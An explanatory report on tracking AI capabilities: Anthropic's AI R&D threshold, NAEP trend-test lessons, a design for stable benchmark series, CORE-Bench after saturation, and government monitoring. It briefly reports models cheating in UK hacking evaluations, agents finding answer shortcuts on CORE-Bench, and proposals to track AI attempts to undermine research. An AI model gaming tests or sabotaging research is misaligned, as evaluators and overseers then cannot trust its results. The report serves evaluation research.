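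METR could disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The public summary of the assessment also left out details about how close the estimate was to 2. In its public *Risk Report* (2026) that August, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic described the estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97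 from one of the indicators in the private report.

The public wording was compatible with that estimate but didn't show how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

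### How much faster researchers would have to work

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why making researchers twice as fast doesn't double the speed of AI progress. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms. How fast algorithms improve also depends partly on computing power, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, which means that algorithms improve in proportion to the square root of researchers' speed. If AI makes researchers U times as fast and nothing else changes, algorithms improve √U times as fast. In Anthropic's example, algorithms and computing power each contribute half of normal progress, so the overall rate becomes

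(1 + √U) / 2.

| Researchers' speed | Improvement in algorithms | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Overall progress doubles only when researchers become nine times as fast. Cotra thinks the necessary speedup is now closer to tenfold, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so later improvements take more work.

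In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate, but both figures are rough. Staff voted by adding emoji to Slack messages, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. If the model actually made staff four times as fast, the same formula would give an overall acceleration of 1.5, well short of the threshold.

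The calculation also shows how much Anthropic's April clarification mattered. If "doubling" had referred to researchers' productivity, the median answer in the earlier survey would already have met the threshold. Under the definition Anthropic chose, doubling productivity raises overall progress by only about a fifth. Anthropic said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, and the new wording may well describe what the company had always meant. But a reader who thought the original wording referred to productivity would have expected the threshold to apply much sooner.

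### Crossing the threshold without a model that meets it

Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and she had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 9 November, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it said in a new filing for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true. The system card was about one model, while the filing relied on the company's overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". The policy allows this because it covers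 progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

So a test of Mythos 5.2 could not have settled the question. Evaluators used to ask whether a model could do a particular kind of work, but the threshold now also depends on how quickly the company's models are improving. A forecast can give an earlier warning than a test, but outsiders can't check it by running an existing model.

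Crossing a threshold also has weaker automatic consequences than it used to. Under version 2.0, Anthropic remained committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.4, its plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, detailed records of all critical AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it clearly leads every competitor, but says it may also pause at other times. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

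*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Adapting the tests or moving the standard

A threshold tied permanently to its original tests would have worked badly. In its first policy, Anthropic counted a model's ability to complete tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as one sign of dangerous autonomy. Public models can now complete much longer tasks, so every leading model would meet that test. Anthropic had also decided by 2024 that self-replication at the level it first considered didn't justify stronger safeguards. If it had kept the old trigger, it might have spent effort on the wrong risk.

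This defence works better for changing a test than for changing the ability the threshold describes. In early February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could automate entry-level research. The current research threshold no longer includes that level and instead requires models that could replace the entire research staff, or a doubling of overall progress. The earlier threshold's main reporting duty didn't disappear, because Anthropic had already agreed to write sabotage reports for its more capable models. But the company now has to declare the research threshold crossed at a later point than before. Version 3.4 itself suggests that earlier and more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

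The July revision also made the threshold harder to cross, since AI that only offset a slowdown would no longer count. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later. A company that changed its definitions only to avoid such an announcement would be unlikely to make one, or to give METR so much access beforehand. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, so the company had not redefined the threshold in the three weeks since the announcement.

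Anthropic probably had to replace saturated tests with judgement for AI research, but doing so gave it more control over the result. The company defines the threshold, produces most of the evidence and decides how much of it the public sees. METR used its access to check the conclusion, but other researchers can't repeat its analysis without the same data.

Outsiders have even less evidence about persuasion. OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating it when recent models were rated "medium", so its safety tests would no longer show whether a later model had reached the level that once would have blocked its release.

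## How could a test series stay stable while new tests are added?

Evaluators could run two tests side by side, keeping one fixed to measure the trend and continuing to update the other. The United States has done this for schoolchildren's reading and mathematics since the mid-1980s, which has preserved a record going back to the early 1970s. But the fixed test has become dated, needed revisions and lost funding. Evaluators of AI would face the same problems, as well as leaked questions and developers withdrawing old models.

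### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils and reports results for groups, not individuals. Educational Testing Service (ETS) took over the assessment in 1983 and redesigned it. Before then, in some subjects, all the pupils in a room worked through the same booklet while they listened to the questions on tape. ETS gave pupils in the same room different booklets, dropped the tapes and used item response theory to put the results on one scale.

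In 1986, the second round under the new design seemed to show that 17-year-olds had become much worse readers in only two years. Haertel (2016) writes in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the drop was too large to be credible. Nine-year-olds' scores fell less, and 13-year-olds' scores rose slightly. NAEP decided not to report the 1986 reading results.

Finding a probable cause took years. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected the changes to the assessment but couldn't estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, reported that an expert panel also blamed the changes, although one member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, argued that the declines were real.

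NAEP ran further tests in 1988 to investigate the 1986 drop in reading scores, and Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that the drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Questions had moved to other places in the booklets and followed different questions, which apparently made them harder even though the wording was the same. The analysis still found a slight decline at all three ages in 1986, followed by a recovery, and described the results as "not fully understood". Most of the drop therefore probably came from the change in context, but some of it may have reflected a real decline in reading ability.

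The report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," but Beaton conceded in the next sentence that nobody could follow this rule exactly. Zwick (1992) writes that the anomaly made NAEP much more cautious about seemingly trivial changes.

### A fixed test beside a changing one

When ETS introduced its new design, it also kept a smaller version of the old assessment, including its tape recordings. This version became the long-term trend test. The larger assessment, known as main NAEP, changed with school curricula and got new scales for mathematics in 1990 and reading in 1992, so its current trends begin in those years.

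Keeping questions the same doesn't guarantee that they keep measuring the same thing. In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen describes a science question about acid rain that NAEP used from 1978 to 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils knew more science. NAEP later dropped the science trend test because much of its content was out of date.

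In 2004, NAEP updated the reading and mathematics trend tests. It stopped using tape recordings, replaced some reading passages and allowed special arrangements for pupils with disabilities. To measure the effect, it ran the old and new versions in the same year, which NAEP calls a bridge study. Nine-year-olds averaged 219 points in reading under the old procedures and 216 under the new ones. The difference was 7 points at the 10th percentile, among weak readers, and 1 point at the 90th, among strong readers. Haertel attributes this mainly to the new rules, which excluded fewer pupils with disabilities. Adjusting every score by the average difference of 3 points would therefore have been wrong for both weak and strong readers. NAEP instead reported both sets of results for 2004, one for comparison with earlier years and one with later years.

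Kolen compared four ways to preserve the trend:

| Design | Main advantage | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a separate trend test unchanged | No new links needed | Questions become dated |
| Make small updates to the trend test | Established methods can link the versions | Two programmes to run, and no major changes |
| Use main NAEP alone, linking old and new versions | One programme | Links rest on strong assumptions, and one bad link can break the trend |
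| Overlap old and new versions of main NAEP | More than one chance to get a link right | Two tests and several scales at once |

He considered the second and fourth designs the most promising. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) similarly recommends revising the content in small, continuous steps instead of occasional large ones.

### The two tests in 2026

The long-term trend assessment and main NAEP both still exist. The National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9- and 13-Year-Olds* (2026) reports that nine-year-olds gained 4 points in reading and mathematics between 2022 and 2025. According to NAEP, 13-year-olds' scores had not changed significantly since 2023, and their reading score did not differ significantly from the 1971 score. Main NAEP couldn't have supported the comparison with 1971, because its reading trend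 starts in 1992.

But the trend test has an uncertain future. Seventeen-year-olds last took it in 2012, according to The Hill's *With student scores flailing, DOGE changes to national tests raise red flags*. Blad (2025) reported in *Trump Admin. Abruptly Cancels National Exam for High Schoolers* that the government had cancelled their next one. The National Assessment Governing Board cut the 2029 trend test in May 2025. A year later it restored some of the other tests it had cut and offered states more results from main NAEP, according to K-12 Dive (2026). Its *Assessment Schedule* (2026) shows no trend test from 2028 to 2032.

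This happened even though a 2002 law requires trend tests at ages 9, 13 and 17. An AI trend series could be just as vulnerable, because a fixed test produces less news in any one year than a new test does.

### Step 1: freeze a core

An AI version would start with a core of tasks whose wording, answer keys and time limits never change. Experts would have to check every task first, because later corrections would interrupt the series. The tasks should range from ones that older models can solve to ones that no model can. ETS similarly wanted few pupils to get all of its reading questions right or all of them wrong.

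The core also needs to be large. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to ensure that the gaps between models exceed the expected noise, adding questions if necessary. Reliably separating scores of 92% and 90% takes about 1,570 questions at the usual 95% standard, and halving the gap quadruples that number. Comparing the models question by question usually reduces it. Running this many multiple-choice questions is affordable, but at FrontierCode's average of $6.72 per task, the same number of tasks would cost about $10,600 per model.

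The core's main weakness is contamination. Evaluators can keep the tasks private, but to test a closed model they normally have to send the tasks to the developer's servers. They can detect leaks by writing more tasks than the core needs, randomly assigning each one to the core or a sealed reserve, and testing models on a newly opened part of the reserve each year. A model that does much better on the core than on the reserve was probably trained on core tasks.

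This check can miss moderate leaks. Suppose a model would score 70% on either set, and evaluators compare 400 core tasks with 100 from the reserve. A gap of up to 10 points could be due to chance. Opening 400 reserve tasks would reduce that margin to about 6 points, but evaluators would then need 400 new ones for the next check. Even without leaks, the core will eventually saturate as models improve, and the ARC Prize competition showed that keeping it private won't prevent this.

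### Step 2: keep changing the outer set

A second, outer set of tasks would cover new abilities and replace questions that have become too easy. Akhtar and colleagues recommend periodic refreshes, questions written to defeat current models, and hidden subsets that evaluators rotate. They cite Dynabench, which continually updates its questions, as an example.

There is little evidence that refreshing a test keeps it useful. Akhtar and colleagues base their advice to refresh tests on examples and a general argument, not on a comparison of refreshed and static tests. LiveBench refreshes its questions regularly, yet its top models were almost tied at around 79%. New questions reduce the risk that models have memorized the answers, but they don't necessarily show which of the best models is better.

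Writing good questions continuously is expensive, and each new set makes it harder to tell whether scores changed because of the models or the questions. The 1990 NAEP report recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. AI evaluators could likewise count a new task in the current ranking immediately but include it in the trend only from its second round. If rounds were six months apart, a new ability would start to affect the trend six months after it affected the ranking.

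### Step 3: run old and new versions together

Before replacing a large part of the outer set, evaluators would run the old and new versions on the same models at about the same time. These models should range from weak to strong, because a change can affect weak and strong models differently, as NAEP's change in 2004 did with weak and strong readers.

Running GPT-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index cost $2,322. At that price, testing 20 models on two versions would cost about $93,000, and newer tests are more expensive. Each link between versions also adds random error, and Haertel notes that this error accumulates over time. If each link had a standard error of one point, a comparison across four links would have a standard error of two points.

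The biggest problem is that developers withdraw old models. When a developer announces a withdrawal, evaluators can quickly run the model on every current test, but not on tests that don't exist yet. Evaluators can store copies of open-weight models, so a few of these could serve as permanent anchors that are run on every version of the series. But the best models are usually closed, so these anchors would link scores across versions most reliably for weaker models and least reliably at the frontier.

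### Step 4: preserve the harness and graders

NAEP kept using its tape recordings on the trend test for two decades after dropping them elsewhere. The AI equivalent is to archive the harness with its prompts, software versions, time limits and number of attempts. Any language model used for grading should be open-weight, so that no developer can withdraw it. Evaluators should also store all the models' answers. They can then have a new grader grade the old answers and measure how much its grades differ from the original ones, without running the old models again.

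Keeping ageing software working costs money. A frozen grader may also start to misjudge answers from models more capable than it is. A frozen harness can hold back newer models, as the standard harness may have done with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators could run each model in both the frozen harness and the best one available, and publish the results as two separate series. This would double the cost of testing, but readers could see how much of a gain depended on the harness.

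### Step 5: publish the retirement rule in advance

Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark makers to decide from the start how they will revise, expand or retire a test once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. They also want leaderboards to publish confidence intervals and the spread of scores among the top models, so readers can see when this happens.

Under one possible rule, a test would leave the main ranking after two consecutive rounds in which the first- and fifth-ranked models are statistically tied and both score within three points of the ceiling. Requiring scores near the ceiling would protect tests on which progress has only stalled, as it once had on ARC-AGI-1. Experts would have to estimate the ceiling, and waiting for a second round would keep some saturated tests in the ranking longer than necessary. The thresholds would also be somewhat arbitrary, but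 if the rule were public, outsiders could at least see when a benchmark's maker departed from it.

Evaluators could still run a retired test occasionally, since it can reveal that a model has become worse. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) compares this to the checks programmers run after changing software. If a model's MMLU score falls by 20 points after its developer changes the training data, something has gone wrong, even if MMLU can no longer rank the best models.

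### How hard should a new test be?

El Filali and Bedar recommend making a new test hard enough that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch. They consider a benchmark "already dead" if the top model scores 80% on it. They also cite advice from Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, to aim for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models could become three times as good and still score zero.

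At first, such a test can hardly rank models. If a model fails all of 100 tasks, its true success rate could be as high as 3%, so two models that both score zero may differ considerably. Near the top of the recommended range, 100 tasks are barely enough to separate a model that scores 10% from one that scores 20%.

Scores on two recent hard tests, ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index, started near zero, but within about a year both tests clearly separated the leading models (ARC-AGI-3 only in its standard harness). The early scores were useful as a baseline for later results.

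These two examples may make hard tests look more useful than they are, since people pay less attention to hard tests on which scores don't rise. A test built to Press's extreme standard could not measure progress until models had improved enormously. It seems safer for a trend series to combine some tasks of this kind with others that current models sometimes solve.

### What CORE-Bench measured after accuracy saturated

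Evaluators can also get more out of a saturated test by measuring something other than accuracy. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried this with CORE-Bench Hard. An agent receives a published paper's code and data, has to get the code running, and answers questions about the results. The test seemed saturated after Nicholas Carlini submitted a Claude Code harness that scored near the ceiling once he had corrected a few grading errors by hand. The researchers object to what they call "retire-and-replace", the habit of switching to a harder test at this point.

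Researchers first checked whether the high scores on CORE-Bench were genuine. They used language models to help search the agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the test's tasks, such as wrong answer keys. Another 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file already in the folder. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults. The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new. Accuracy was still saturated, with one agent at 100% and several at 97.4%.

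Correcting the test also broke the comparison between its old and new scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives GPT-5 at medium effort a score of 26.7% on CORE-Bench Hard, using a harness called CORE-Agent. On v1.1, the same model at the same setting scored 84.6% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness. None of that 58-point difference is progress in the model. Evaluators would have to run one harness on both versions to find out how much of it came from the tasks and how much from the harness.

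Nadgir and colleagues wrote 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, which the original test didn't cover. All 12 agents scored between 84.2% and 100% on these tasks, so the agents' ability seems to carry over to other fields. The researchers describe the top five agents as statistically indistinguishable, but this means little with so few tasks. They used the default setting from Akhtar and colleagues, which counts 19 tasks as about four. At that setting, an agent would have to score below about 53% to be distinguishable from one with a perfect score. A retirement rule based on this setting could remove a small test long before it stopped being useful.

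A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% in Codex CLI but 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and another harness, OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. With the best harness for each task, both models would have scored 100%.

The differences may be partly due to how agents fixed problems. In the logs, agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly, compared with 67.8% when they abandoned the original code and wrote their own. The gap was similar (96% and 68%) on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, which suggests it isn't simply due to agents rewriting code more often on harder tasks.

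Cost can distinguish models that have the same accuracy. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Dollar costs also depend on developers' prices, so a long-term series would need to record the amount of text processed as well.

The researchers ran each of five agents five more times and asked how confident they were in their answers. The agents succeeded in 93% of the runs, but their stated confidence averaged only 32.1%. None of them was better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. This is a serious weakness for anyone deciding which results to check, and accuracy alone would not have revealed it. More accurate agents were also more consistent, though five agents are too few to establish a pattern.

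These measurements can't restore the accuracy trend, but they could form new trends. For that, evaluators would have to record costs, repeated runs and full logs from a test's first day, not only after it saturates.

Five of the researchers also tried to reproduce results from 20 papers. They attempted each paper at least once by hand and at least once with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4. Across 50 sessions, working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true speedup may be larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the agent sessions did. The agent did essentially all the work in 19 of its 25 sessions.

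The speedup is statistically significant, but the participants were co-authors who knew when they were using the agent. The experiment also had no independently verified answers, so it measured how quickly people finished but not whether they were right.

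## Who would maintain a shared list of capabilities to track?

Developers choose which abilities to measure and can stop measuring them at any time, as OpenAI did with persuasion. A public body could keep a list of capabilities and measure each one every year, even if companies lost interest in it. Several governments and international organisations have begun work of this kind, but have so far made more progress in choosing what to measure than in measuring it the same way each time. The UK government's hacking tests neared the limit of what they could measure within months of its first report on trends.

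### Why no single organisation has much reason to pay

A long, stable series of measurements is what economists call a public good, because once someone publishes it, anyone can use it without paying. Suppose a series costs $1 million a year and is worth $50,000 a year to each of 100 governments, companies and research groups. Together they would get five times what it costs, but none of them would pay for it alone.

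Developers and testing firms also gain more from spending the money on new tests, which do more to promote a developer's latest model or help customers choose between current ones. Sponsors can also lose interest in an unsaturated test because scores hardly rise. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held a yearly contest in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, say they understand that Amazon ended it because progress was slower than the company had hoped. A government that wanted to know when robots would start to affect warehouse jobs would have had good reason to continue the contest.

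Non-profits have supplied some of the best series so far, including METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index. Whittlestone and Clark argue that projects at think tanks and companies have "less of a guaranteed long-term focus than mandated government functions". But a government mandate doesn't guarantee continuity either, since NAEP's trend tests have a gap even though the law requires them.

### The 2021 proposal for government monitoring

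Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own capacity to track AI. They define measurement as reducing uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating that measurement over time. Under their plan, governments would set the questions and keep the core data, while universities and companies would do some of the technical work.

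Facial recognition was one of their main examples. In 2018, the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. A year later, NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found significant differences between groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to turn such occasional audits into a continuous record. They also suggested tracking ImageNet together with harder variants, one of which depicts the same kinds of object in cartoons or sculptures. The original test would continue the old record, and the gap between scores on it and on the variants would show how well systems handled unfamiliar images.

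They saw a risk that a government would set up a measurement body whose results never reached the people making decisions. They therefore recommended starting with small pilot projects, each answering a question policymakers already had.

Their assumption that governments would test only what any customer could buy, without access to companies' internal information, is outdated. METR's assessment of Anthropic depended on such access. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, along with protection for whistleblowers. Otherwise, it argues, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed.

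### Four broad reports on AI capabilities

Four publications cover AI capabilities broadly enough to be a starting point for a shared list. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents results from a government's own tests. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI against human abilities, using a method it describes in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published evidence. Stanford University's AI Index collects statistics on AI, including benchmark results.

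| Publication | What it tracks | Who chose the contents | Editions | Can readers compare editions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Frontier AI Trends Report | hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, effects on society | the institute itself | one, December 2025 | no second edition yet, but the first compares results over time |
| OECD AI Capability Indicators | nine human abilities, from language to handling objects | about 30 experts, with 25 reviewers | one trial version, June 2025 | the OECD intends this, but has yet to update the ratings |
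| International AI Safety Report | capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | an international group of experts | January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates | mostly in words |
| Stanford AI Index | benchmark results, research activity and other statistics | a steering committee | yearly | only where the underlying tests continue |

The AI Index can follow a capability only as long as someone keeps running the tests it draws on. The OECD criticizes it for reporting benchmark results without comparing them with human abilities, which leaves non-specialists unsure what the scores mean. The OECD makes the same criticism of MLCommons, an industry consortium. This criticism applies less to AILuminate, MLCommons' test of how safely chatbots respond to hazardous requests, because a safety test doesn't need a human score for comparison.

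The International AI Safety Report has unusually broad political support. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the experts who guided the 2026 edition, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026). But its writers found a yearly schedule too slow, and their Transformer article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains why they started publishing updates between editions. These updates keep readers current, but the report reviews other people's studies, so it can show a trend only if those studies keep using the same tests.

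### The UK's tests of hacking

The UK institute can produce a trend series more easily because it runs its own tests. It has evaluated more than 30 leading models, usually running each task ten times per model. The best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. On tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute also studies persuasion, which OpenAI has stopped tracking.

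Outsiders can't easily check these results because the report combines scores, avoids comparing particular models or developers, and leaves out the details of high-risk tasks. Secrecy helps keep the tasks out of training data and away from people who might misuse them, but it also prevents outsiders from confirming that the tasks stayed the same. There is also no public timetable for future editions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives no date for the next one, and the UK AI Security Institute's list of publications up to late October 2026 listed no new edition.

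The report's figure for hacking became outdated within months, faster than a yearly report could correct it. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026, it disclosed in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that by February its internal estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Task length grows 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done substantially better than either trend predicted.

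The two models also solved almost all of the longest tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Without the limit, their success rates would have been too high to estimate a reliable time horizon. The limit therefore keeps the series usable for longer, but it also affects the trend. The UK AI Security Institute has found that letting models use more computing power changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve.

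The institute also estimates how many months open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by finding older closed models that perform about as well. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. This measure depends less on a test's scale because it doesn't require equal steps between scores. Stretching the scale would not change the models' order or release dates. But the lag can't show how fast the leading models are improving, since it stays the same if both groups speed up together.

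### The OECD's comparison with human abilities

The OECD has tested 15-year-olds around the world for 25 years through PISA, and *From PISA to AI* describes its long-term aim as "a PISA for AI". The OECD's nine scales for AI each have five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to every aspect of the human ability (level 5). The OECD reasons that human abilities change little, so the scales should stay useful as benchmarks are replaced. When a benchmark saturates, experts can link a new one to the next level. Where no good test exists, they use their judgement. The OECD plans to start developing tests for some of these gaps in 2027.

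The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the first ratings, which describe AI as of November 2024. Experts rated AI at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and memory, and at level 2 for the other five abilities, including problem solving and robotics.

The rules for assigning a level aren't yet firm enough for a trend series. The overview requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, whereas the chapter on methods says that a rated system has all of them. Language models had most of the language abilities at level 3 but reasoned unreliably and invented facts, so they get level 3 under the first rule and level 2 under the second. If the experts applied the stricter rule next time, the rating could fall even though models had improved. The OECD acknowledges that the scales are also inconsistent about the level at which AI will stop inventing facts, and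 it may correct this.

Delay is a more immediate problem. The OECD had planned to update the ratings at the beginning of 2026 and to start monthly surveys of experts that year. In July, it still called the indicators a beta version and said the first full version would follow. Meanwhile, *The OECD AI exposure measure* has used them to estimate which occupations are closest to what AI can do. If that estimate still relies on the 2024 ratings, it misses very rapid progress since then.

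### Shared software and joint tests

Evaluators can share testing software without agreeing on a list of capabilities to track. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, the software METR now uses for running tests, in April 2024, and added a public collection of dozens of tests that November. When two organisations run a task in the same software, the software is less likely to be the cause of a difference in their scores. They still need to agree on prompts, limits and the number of attempts.

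The international network of government AI institutes has gone further by running joint tests. It began in November 2024 as a network of "AI Safety Institutes". In December 2025 it changed its name to refer to measurement instead of safety, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes an exercise with two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Members wrote 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, ran more than 130,000 prompts related to cybersecurity, and set 40 hacking tasks for AI agents. Another exercise, in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats.

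These exercises mainly served to improve testing methods, and their results don't form a series. They could start one if the network tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 again in later exercises, as reference points.

The network's published agreements also concern methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the network's list of agreed practices and open questions. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports that members completed their first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. Governments that follow the guidance should run tests more consistently, but they can still choose different capabilities to test.

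The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has assessed particular models with the UK institute. In July 2026 they reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was behind the leading closed American models at hacking. Such assessments would show a trend only if the two agencies kept using the same tests or linked new tests to the old ones.

### What the law requires developers to measure

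Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act gives little guidance on what this means. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; hacking; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The code doesn't prescribe a fixed test for any of them.

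In its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools, but likewise doesn't define how much evaluation is enough.

El Filali and Bedar think regulators are holding back from writing detailed technical rules because the rules would quickly become obsolete. The resulting flexibility makes results harder to compare, because two developers can both comply while using different hacking tests, and one developer can change its tests from one model to the next. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that if governments didn't help set the standards, companies might "mark their own work".

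### Fourteen measures of AI research

Researchers have already written a detailed agenda for tracking one capability. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this has. Some are benchmarks, but the authors note that benchmarks saturate quickly and mostly cover programming. A high score also doesn't show how much work a company actually gives to AI. Many of the other measures would therefore come from companies' own surveys and records, as in these examples:

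| Measure | What it could show | What companies would have to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | how fast AI is improving | calculate it from existing data, and possibly run more tests |
| How researchers divide their time | which work AI has taken over | install tracking software and protect privacy |
| Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of review | whether human checks are adequate | label AI-produced work and follow it up |
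| Attempts by AI systems to undermine research | whether AI needs closer supervision | define an incident and build ways to detect it |

A saturated test can still be useful for the first measure, because the computing power needed to score 95% can keep falling after every leading model has reached that score.

Chan and colleagues recommend combining measures because each has weaknesses. One measure is computing power's share of research spending, which should rise as AI replaces staff. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff has a share of 75%. If computing becomes 50% more expensive, the share rises to 82% with no additional automation. Records of staff numbers and working time would help show whether a rise came from automation or higher prices.

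Some of these figures would be commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. But totals hide each company's figure only if enough companies contribute. If only two did, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

### Objections to an official list

An official list could commit governments to poor measures. In their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark suggested monitoring progress with ImageNet and SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, but neither is much use for measuring today's best models. Most of the capabilities they discussed still matter, including autonomous hacking, synthetic images and robotics. The clearest omission is AI that does AI research, which none of their suggested pilot projects covered. A list of capabilities therefore seems to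 last longer than a list of tests, but its maintainers would still need a regular procedure for adding new capabilities.

Developers might also train their models to do well on official tests. Whittlestone and Clark saw some benefit in competition and suggested that governments rank AI systems by traits such as fairness. Such rankings would help only if a higher score meant a fairer system. Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder to train for them, but it doesn't stop models from cheating during a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Evaluators who have committed to tracking a capability, rather than to using a particular test, can at least replace a test that models have learned to game.

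The list would also reflect the priorities of whoever wrote it. The UK's security institute tracks hacking and dangerous biology, while the OECD's education researchers have scales for creativity and robotics but none for hacking. These bodies would have to agree on what matters most to write a single list. Or they could keep separate lists and start a shared series with the capabilities that appear on more than one list. Hacking is an obvious candidate, since it is on the UK's list and in the EU's code of practice.

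Governments can agree on the need for better measurement even when they disagree about regulation. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Tiedrich (2026) notes that the EU, China and the United States have chosen different policies, but sees a growing consensus that current evaluations fall short.

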